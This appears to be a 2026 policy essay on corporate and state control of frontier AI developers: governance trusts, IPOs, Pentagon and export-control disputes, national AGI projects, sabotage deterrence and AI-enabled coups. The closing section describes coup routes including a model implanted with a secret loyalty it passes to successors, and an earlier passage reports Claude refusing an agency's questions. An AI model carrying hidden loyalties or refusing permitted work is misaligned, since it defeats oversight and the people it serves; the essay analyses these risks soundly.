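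After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would probably do so through a class of employee shares. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these shares, which vote only on certain protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects the mission from outside investors much better than from the people who run the company. Anthropic may have intended this, since it told investors that its founders were especially well suited to look after its mission.

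OpenAI's Foundation has more formal power than the trust because it chooses all of the company's directors. But it owns about a quarter of the company and gets richer as the company grows. The trustees have no such stake in the company they oversee, so they have less to lose if they slow it down.

### Going public

Anthropic completed its initial public offering in November 2026. The public bought about $81 billion of shares, excluding an option for extra shares, and seven technology companies bought $26 billion privately. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after costs. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering but had not chosen a date. It said listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out while private.

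A company that lists its shares on a stock exchange must publish regular accounts. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic had to disclose that it made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue over nine months. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, including statements about safety. But the accounts are mostly meant to inform investors. They need not include a new model's results on a dangerous-capability test unless those results matter to the business.

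Anthropic's stock market listing did not change its directors' duty to weigh its mission against profit. The mission is meant to benefit humanity, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation to enforce that duty. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

A listed company usually faces more pressure to grow, partly because a falling share price reduces the value of its employees' pay. Anthropic has some protection, since public shareholders cannot win a general vote against its founders, and it has warned them that it may give up opportunities for its mission. However, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as playing down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, and as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. A developer that believes this would feel pressure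 to hurry even if it had no shareholders.

### Money from Gulf states

State-owned funds in the Gulf hold minority stakes in several American developers, but these give them little formal power. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. The Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and the trust and the founders choose Anthropic's, so a fund could not elect anyone to either board by buying ordinary shares.

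A Gulf state may care more about compute than voting rights. In 2025 OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The deal is separate from MGX's investment, and the American government controls the export of the chips. But the same state influences MGX, the land and the electricity, and can negotiate about all three at once.

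In a leaked 2025 memo to staff, Amodei argued that Anthropic should seek Gulf money on purely financial terms while still opposing large training centres in the region. He conceded that investors could gain influence without votes, because a company that wants more of their money has a reason to please them. The $117 billion from Anthropic's listing should weaken that incentive, at least until the company needs money again.

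### Whether the market favours a few firms

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the cost of developing AI pushes the market towards a few large firms. A developer pays for training before it has sold anything, but serving each extra customer is cheap by comparison. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 per unit of use to run, a company that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $6. The larger company could charge $3 and make a good profit, but the smaller one could not cover its costs at that price.

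A shortage of researchers can add to this advantage, as can the data that developers collect from users. Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that control several stages of production, such as cloud computing and the models that run on it, because they can favour their own products.

So far, size has not protected the leading developers well. Anthropic's revenue was only $386 million in 2024, but by May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then lost some ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Developers must also pay to train each new generation of models, so last year's spending gives them limited protection. Open-weight models let other firms sell similar abilities without paying the full cost of inventing them.

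This is good evidence against a natural monopoly but weaker evidence against a market of four or five firms. The lead has mostly passed between companies that were already large or could raise enormous sums. OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion since 2015, by Christopher's count, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total before its offering at $141 billion. An imitator can enter with much less money, but one that depends on copying does not determine what the frontier looks like.

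Ownership is also more concentrated than it looks from the list of developers, because Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia backed OpenAI's funding in February 2026, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*. Common ownership could make a race less intense if the owners had control, but these investors have no general vote at Anthropic. They also sell chips or cloud computing, so they have more to gain from a race that uses a lot of both.

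### Whether a mission has overruled a commercial interest

No public case clearly shows a mission-protecting structure forcing unwilling managers to give up a large commercial gain. OpenAI's board came closest in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman as CEO. But its stated complaint was about his honesty, not a product or a deal, and it had to give way within days.

The strongest counterexample is OpenAI's decision to keep the non-profit in control, since many investors would probably have preferred a complete separation. But the most important pressure seems to have come from two attorneys general who could take OpenAI to court. The non-profit's legal status gave them a reason to intervene, so the structure helped even though the non-profit's own directors had been pursuing the separation.

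Anthropic's trust has yet to face a public test of this kind. In February 2026 it did not stop the company from dropping its general promise to pause, though the trustees may have agreed with the change. Anthropic has sometimes put its principles ahead of revenue, as when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, but its executives made that choice themselves. OpenAI's managers likewise announced the pauses of summer 2026. These decisions show that executives will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but they are much weaker evidence that a trust or foundation could make them do so.

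## How governments gain control over private developers

Anthropic's executives could refuse the Pentagon's contract terms because a customer cannot normally force a company to sell. But a government can also scare off a company's other customers, restrict its exports and invoke emergency laws, without owning any shares in it.

### Purchasing

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute over these terms in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the limits existed only in the contract. After delivery, Anthropic could not see what the military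 asked Claude, alter the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions if it refused. As Lin pointed out, the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second that national security depended on it.

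On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

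The contract itself mattered little to Anthropic, since it was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.3% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on its other customers was far more dangerous. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic made these estimates for its lawsuit, but they show why a small buyer can have a lot of power if it can frighten larger ones.

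The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same events. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person".

| | The law on adversaries (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
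|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Does the supplier have to be hostile? | Yes | No, though one of the three judges disagreed |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August, and the court permanently blocked the designation | The government won on 25 September, and the designation remains in force |

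The appeals court majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and settled doubts about the law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms. These judges worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

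The evidence of refusals seems thin. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which, according to Lin's order, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. If that kind of unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any developer it chooses, including one that has merely annoyed it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a law traditionally associated with hostile suppliers may now reach American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans.

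In the Pentagon's defence, Thayer (2026) reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. A commander can hardly negotiate a licence during a battle. But this is mainly a reason not to buy Claude, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, and a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for payroll.

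On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. In the meantime, everyone who relies on Anthropic's models in federal work faces risks, which the government "only had to win once" to create, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced, because contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting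 officer tells them to in writing.

Nine months of pressure did not get the Pentagon the terms it wanted. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). After the talks collapsed, however, the military had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. Anthropic had just completed a record share sale, so a developer with a large civilian market can survive losing the military as a customer. A start-up that sold mostly to defence contractors probably could not. The designation may have had most of its effect on other developers, who have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon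 within hours of the break with Anthropic.

### Emergency powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act gives the government more control over companies than purchasing does, because it lets the president require a company to accept a contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the government finance new production and demand information from industry. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

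The best-known use of the Act on AI developers was President Biden's October 2023 order requiring companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The government learned more about the companies' plans but gained no power to stop them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Carrying out Hegseth's threat would have gone much further, and it is unclear whether it would have been legal. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale or who wants a product it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that the phrase covers prices and delivery, not how the military uses a product. Anthropic's case for refusing on the second ground would have been weaker, since the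 military could have received the same model under a contract with two sentences removed. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could refuse a priority order.

Compulsion also works better for obtaining equipment and other existing resources than for producing new research. When Trump used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors in 2020, the company was already preparing to make them, and officials could count how many arrived. A government could likewise requisition chips, give a data centre priority for electricity, or perhaps demand a copy of an existing model. Making unwilling researchers invent the next model would be much harder. They could work slowly or resign, and officials would struggle to tell sabotage from an honest failure.

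### Stopping a release

In June 2026 the American government introduced a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and ten days later it effectively shut two models down.

The voluntary system came from an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Mondaq attributes the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before its wider release. The order requires no licence and sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

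Voluntary reviews can become hard to refuse. Steptoe notes that participation brings incentives, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests it may become an industry norm. A developer that takes part also gives up some control over how officials judge its model. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the criteria are classified, the government will share its results only "as appropriate", and companies have little opportunity to contest the decision that a model is covered.

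On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering its newly launched models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. iClarified's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government cited national security but gave no specific details. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. American export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

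*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Sean Mitchell, 2026) explains that a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government first let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

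This is the strongest power over a finished model that the American government has used so far. It took effect within hours, needed no vote in Congress and cost the Treasury almost nothing. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit might not have got far, because the 2018 law behind the Commerce Department's export controls exempts them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

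The episode is weaker evidence that the government can make AI safer with such controls. The government imposed them because of worries about the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and the public cannot tell how much the safeguards improved in 18 days. The order also stopped only one developer, giving its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Starting with a small group of users gives officials time to object before thousands of businesses depend on the model, and a developer might well prefer an early objection to a sudden shutdown. But companies also limit previews because they are short of computing power or want to find faults, so a limited launch does not by itself show that a government set the timing.

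That year, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, while the Commerce Department held back the company's models until officials were satisfied with them. State control can therefore make a developer more or less careful, depending on which department exercises it.

### Ownership

The American government became a major shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel announced that the government would receive 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government had already promised Intel this money: $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that it had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from an award for secure military chips.

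The US government gained very little formal control over Intel when it took a stake in the company. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. It also gave up profit-sharing and repayment conditions on $2.2 billion of earlier grants. But it received the right to buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel's share of its contract manufacturing business falls below 51%. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories, so the government can influence Intel's strategy without voting. The president's informal power was even more obvious. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

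In 2026 there were talks about the government taking a 5% stake in AI companies. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake in the company would be worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. If the shares carried no votes, the government could not use them to delay a release, appoint a director or demand a test result. Even voting shares would give it little control over OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors.

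Under Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% stake, the government's control would depend on the type of share. If Meta issued enough new one-vote shares to give the government half the company, the government would have about a third of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares would still give him about two-fifths. In a company with only one class of share, a 50% stake would let the government block any ordinary shareholder resolution.

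The state already has something like a non-voting stake in every profitable American company, because it takes 21% of taxable profits. The table shows what the state would receive from each $100 of profit if a company paid out everything left after this tax as dividends. The figures exclude tax on the dividends.

| State's shareholding | Corporate tax | Dividends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21.00 | $0 | $21.00 |
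| 5% | $21.00 | $3.95 | $24.95 |
| 50% | $21.00 | $39.50 | $60.50 |

For a mature company, a 5% government stake is much like raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to about 25%, but it is harder to reverse. Shares are more useful to the public when a company makes losses or pays no dividends, as fast-growing AI companies often do, because the shares can gain value long before there is any profit to tax.

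### Whether an owner can regulate fairly

The case for public shares is partly that taxpayers funded much of the early research on AI. If AI replaces a lot of human labour, income will move from wages to profits, and most people would receive little of those profits because they own few shares. They also bear the risk of a catastrophe without being paid for it. A public stake would give them part of the gains without requiring Congress to predict which companies will succeed or design a new tax for each product.

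The main objection is that a state with shares in a company has a reason to regulate it gently. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $42.6 billion. A government that owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic might also be quicker to suspend Anthropic's models. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the favouritism, but the state would then profit when the whole industry charged high prices.

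Governments face this conflict to some extent even without shares, since they want tax revenue, jobs and military power from AI companies. A 5% stake would probably add little to these motives, but a 50% stake might well add enough to change decisions, especially if ministers had already spent the expected dividends.

Separating ownership from regulation helps. Norway owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has a separate agency to regulate safety at its offshore platforms. Kalash's ring-fenced fund of non-voting shares rests on similar reasoning. A government that wanted to slow a developer down would still need a law, a contract or an export order.

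### Agreements without legal force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

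Such a promise helps the state even though it has no legal force. A company that tells the public it has independent audits and then avoids them could face claims that it misled investors or customers. Officials can also ask companies about their commitments, and the companies know what else the government can do to them. Anthropic signed four days after losing its case in the appeals court, and three months after the Commerce Department let it switch Fable back on.

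The auditor is the accord's weak point. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, who are therefore reluctant to lose them as clients. If AI developers choose their safety auditors the same way, the government could receive reassuring reports that contain little information. An intelligence chief may be able to find out more, but much of what he learns would be secret, so outsiders could not judge whether he was enforcing the promises or waiving them in return for favours.

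### China and India

China's government can gain a lot of control over a company through a very small holding, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The state's claim on profits is tiny, but its director sees the company's plans and takes part in decisions. This gives the state more control than a 5% stake in OpenAI without votes would.

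Chinese regulators also control public releases. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The process resembles the American review, but it is mandatory. The rules mostly exempt internal research, so they give the state more influence over what chatbots may say than over how fast laboratories develop new models.

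China can also put pressure on researchers. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets. Staff who cannot travel freely find it harder to join a foreign rival, which weakens the threat to leave that OpenAI's employees used successfully in 2023. Some companies respond by leaving China. The Chinese founders of the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese officials then opened a review of the sale, so the move evidently hadn't put Manus beyond the reach of the country where its founders and technology came from.

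Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government provides start-ups with subsidised chips and may take shares in return. The size of its stake depends heavily on timing. If a start-up worth $200 million receives $10 million of computer time and pays in new shares at that valuation, the state gets just under 5%. If the company is worth $2 billion a year later, the state gets only 0.5% for the same help. The state's bargaining position is strongest when a developer is young and has no other way to get chips, and it weakens as private investors arrive. A small stake in a company such as Sarvam AI would give India a share of any success, but the ability to withhold the next batch of chips probably gives it more influence.

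### How a foreign rival changes the bargain

Fear of another country makes it easier for a government to use all these powers. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. In peacetime the judges might have worried less about interfering. A foreign rival also lets ministers portray a company's objections as disloyalty and gives them a reason to keep evidence secret, which makes their decisions harder to challenge.

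But a government in a race also needs the best technology, which can strengthen a company's position. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a danger, White House officials were talking with the company about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started to deploy the model. The technology leaders who apparently persuaded Trump to postpone his order in May had a similar advantage. A company can tell a president that a strict rule would give China the lead, and few presidents will want to risk that being true.

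Which side benefits depends mainly on whether the state can get the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had several other suppliers, and one of them signed within hours. If one developer had been far ahead of the rest, he would have given up much more by banning its products. But a large lead also gives the government a stronger reason to compel the company or take it over. A company probably has the most freedom when it is useful enough that officials don't want to lose it, but not so far ahead that they feel they must control it.

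Companies can strengthen their bargaining position with the government by acting together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. Their employers could have made the Pentagon's threat almost ineffective by insisting on the same two limits as Anthropic. Both companies had a commercial reason not to, because each stood to gain the contracts Anthropic lost.

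## Proposals for one national project or a shared international one

When one AI company refuses a government's terms, the government can turn to another, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms and OpenAI accepted. Some writers want the American government to combine the companies' chips, researchers and models in one national project. Others want countries to share a project, so that none has to fear being shut out. Nobody has tried either with frontier AI, so the arguments rest on historical analogies and guesses about how rivals would respond.

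### The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project in 2024. In *Situational Awareness* he predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. He argued that a start-up could not keep Chinese intelligence agencies away from its model weights, and that company executives should not command what might be a decisive weapon. The state, he argued, could move the most important researchers into secure buildings, put them under a government chain of command and speed up the construction of power plants. He expected companies to keep doing much of the work, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon.

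In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". This was the top recommendation in its annual report, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI equipment in defence supply chains. This was more modest than the name suggests, because the companies would have kept their owners and the state would mainly have been a large, reliable customer.

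The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted several such programmes at once. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (January 2025), argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country could afford several different attempts, which would make it more likely that one succeeds. One programme, with a general in charge, would build a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits are quick to get. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans, guarantees and investment to attract private money. The memo leaves open whether the state should take over any companies.

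Running parallel programmes would give up part of the benefit of pooling computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that merging American computing power would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had before. If three programmes shared the total equally, each would have only about one and a half times what the largest project had before.

The need for public authority is a weaker argument for a national project than it was in 2024, because the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models within hours in June 2026 without owning the company. Security is a better argument, since no company can easily match the resources of a foreign intelligence service.

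### One Western project or several

The fullest comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper concludes that the effects of a single project are very uncertain, but that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. But rivalry also has benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and some publish safety research to appear more responsible. Forethought also thought that governments could prevent much of the harm from racing through regulation. That looks optimistic now, since the main American measures of 2026, the reviews of new models and the White House Accord, are voluntary.

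The effect on theft is less clear. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects a merger to help more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skills to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

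A single project would also have little incentive to sell its best models. Competing companies have to offer customers good products at reasonable prices, which spreads the benefits of AI and gives outsiders the means to check what a developer is doing. A state project could imitate this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But that would be a policy choice, and a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

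### How a longer lead could allow a slower finish

A national project might make development safer by speeding it up at first. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take more precautions when its rival is further behind. Forethought similarly argues that a country with a longer lead can pause for longer just before superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.

In an example with invented numbers, several American companies would finish in 36 months and China in 45. Merging the companies would save the United States a year, roughly what Berg and Ho estimate for scaling compute.

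| What happens | Earliest American finish | Earliest Chinese finish | Time the US can spend on precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies stay separate | Month 36 | Month 45 | 9 months |
| The US merges them and China does nothing | Month 24 | Month 45 | 21 months |
| China responds and saves 9 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| China responds and saves 15 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |

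If China does not respond, the United States can spend a year on safety, finish in month 36 as it would have anyway, and be nine months ahead. But if China merges its own projects and gains more from merging than the United States does, the American lead shrinks and both countries have less time before superintelligence arrives.

China could gain more than the United States if its government is better at forcing companies to merge. That seems unlikely while China is short of advanced chips, because even a merged Chinese project would have much less computing power than the American one. But China could also steal the American models, or slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also delay an American project by months.

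The United States would then have to use its lead for safety, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to "cash in" part of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States would do so, because the Trump administration has said it aims for global AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human goals. A president who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically difficult to stop just before the finish.

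There may not yet be much of a race between states. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. By contrast, the Special Competitive Studies Project says that two Beijing institutes openly work towards AGI with state support. Both can be true, since a research institute is much smaller than a national mobilisation, though an American Manhattan Project for AI might persuade China to begin one.

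### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these beliefs make racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States had to build one. It might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. China might hold back if it did not understand how powerful superintelligence would be, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. It might also hold back if it could not detect the project, but the project would use too much electricity and too many chips to hide. Finally, China might hold back if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too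 close to leave much time for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem. It can stop China from keeping up cheaply by stealing the models, but that gives China a stronger reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also link a decisive advantage to the risk of losing control of AI. For one country to gain such an advantage, AI would probably have to improve so quickly that nobody else could copy it in time. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether methods that controlled one generation of AI still worked on the next.

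They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. These are one state's payoffs in their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

(The table printed in the paper matches this description only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player in the column.)

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. At that point, holding back is worth 10 × 0.11 and racing is worth 2 × 0.11 + 1 × 0.89, both about 1.1. This low threshold for cooperation depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma,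 as in the RAND model when the cost of acceleration is low.

Katzke and Futerman give another example of why a frightened government might race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would accept the 10% risk. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

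The argument is strongest against people who want a national project because they expect total military superiority. It is much weaker against a government that wants better weapons or a richer economy, since rivals have tolerated such gains before. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a national project would gain much less, and rivals would lose their best reason for a pre-emptive attack. But a state that wrongly feared being disarmed could still start a war.

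### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can already wreck each other's AI projects, and that this threat keeps the peace because any state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to stop it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Two months before it appeared, co-author Eric Schmidt's think tank had asked for Manhattan-style programmes.

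A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly damage a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally use missiles. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow some form of inspection. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice a giant facility and probably attack it before it was finished.

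The Special Competitive Studies Project's proposed cluster near Washington would break the rule against building near cities. In its memo, the group also asks the National Security Council for ways to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries use as weapons against the United States, so it too expects sabotage, though mostly by the United States.

Nuclear deterrence works because an attack is hard to miss and the victim can retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before a rival's AI becomes dangerous, on uncertain evidence of its progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that states could see that progress clearly enough or set it back for long enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that deterrence becomes unstable if projects become resistant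 to sabotage. A state that thought its rival was about to move its computers underground might attack while it still could.

Leaders might also refuse to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, especially if politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an obvious surge in a rival's AI capabilities might frighten a government just as much.

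MAIM is probably more useful as a warning about how rivals could react than as a plan for keeping the peace. One large project is easier to find and damage than ordinary commercial AI spread over hundreds of data centres, so a national project would make sabotage more tempting and more effective.

### The danger of a coup

A controlled superintelligence that China never attacked could still end American democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to help. Soldiers may refuse to fire and officials may refuse to sign. AI systems that could do their work would remove this protection, and the paper describes several ways it could happen:

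- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helps to train its successors.
- A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan the takeover, design weapons or break into computers.

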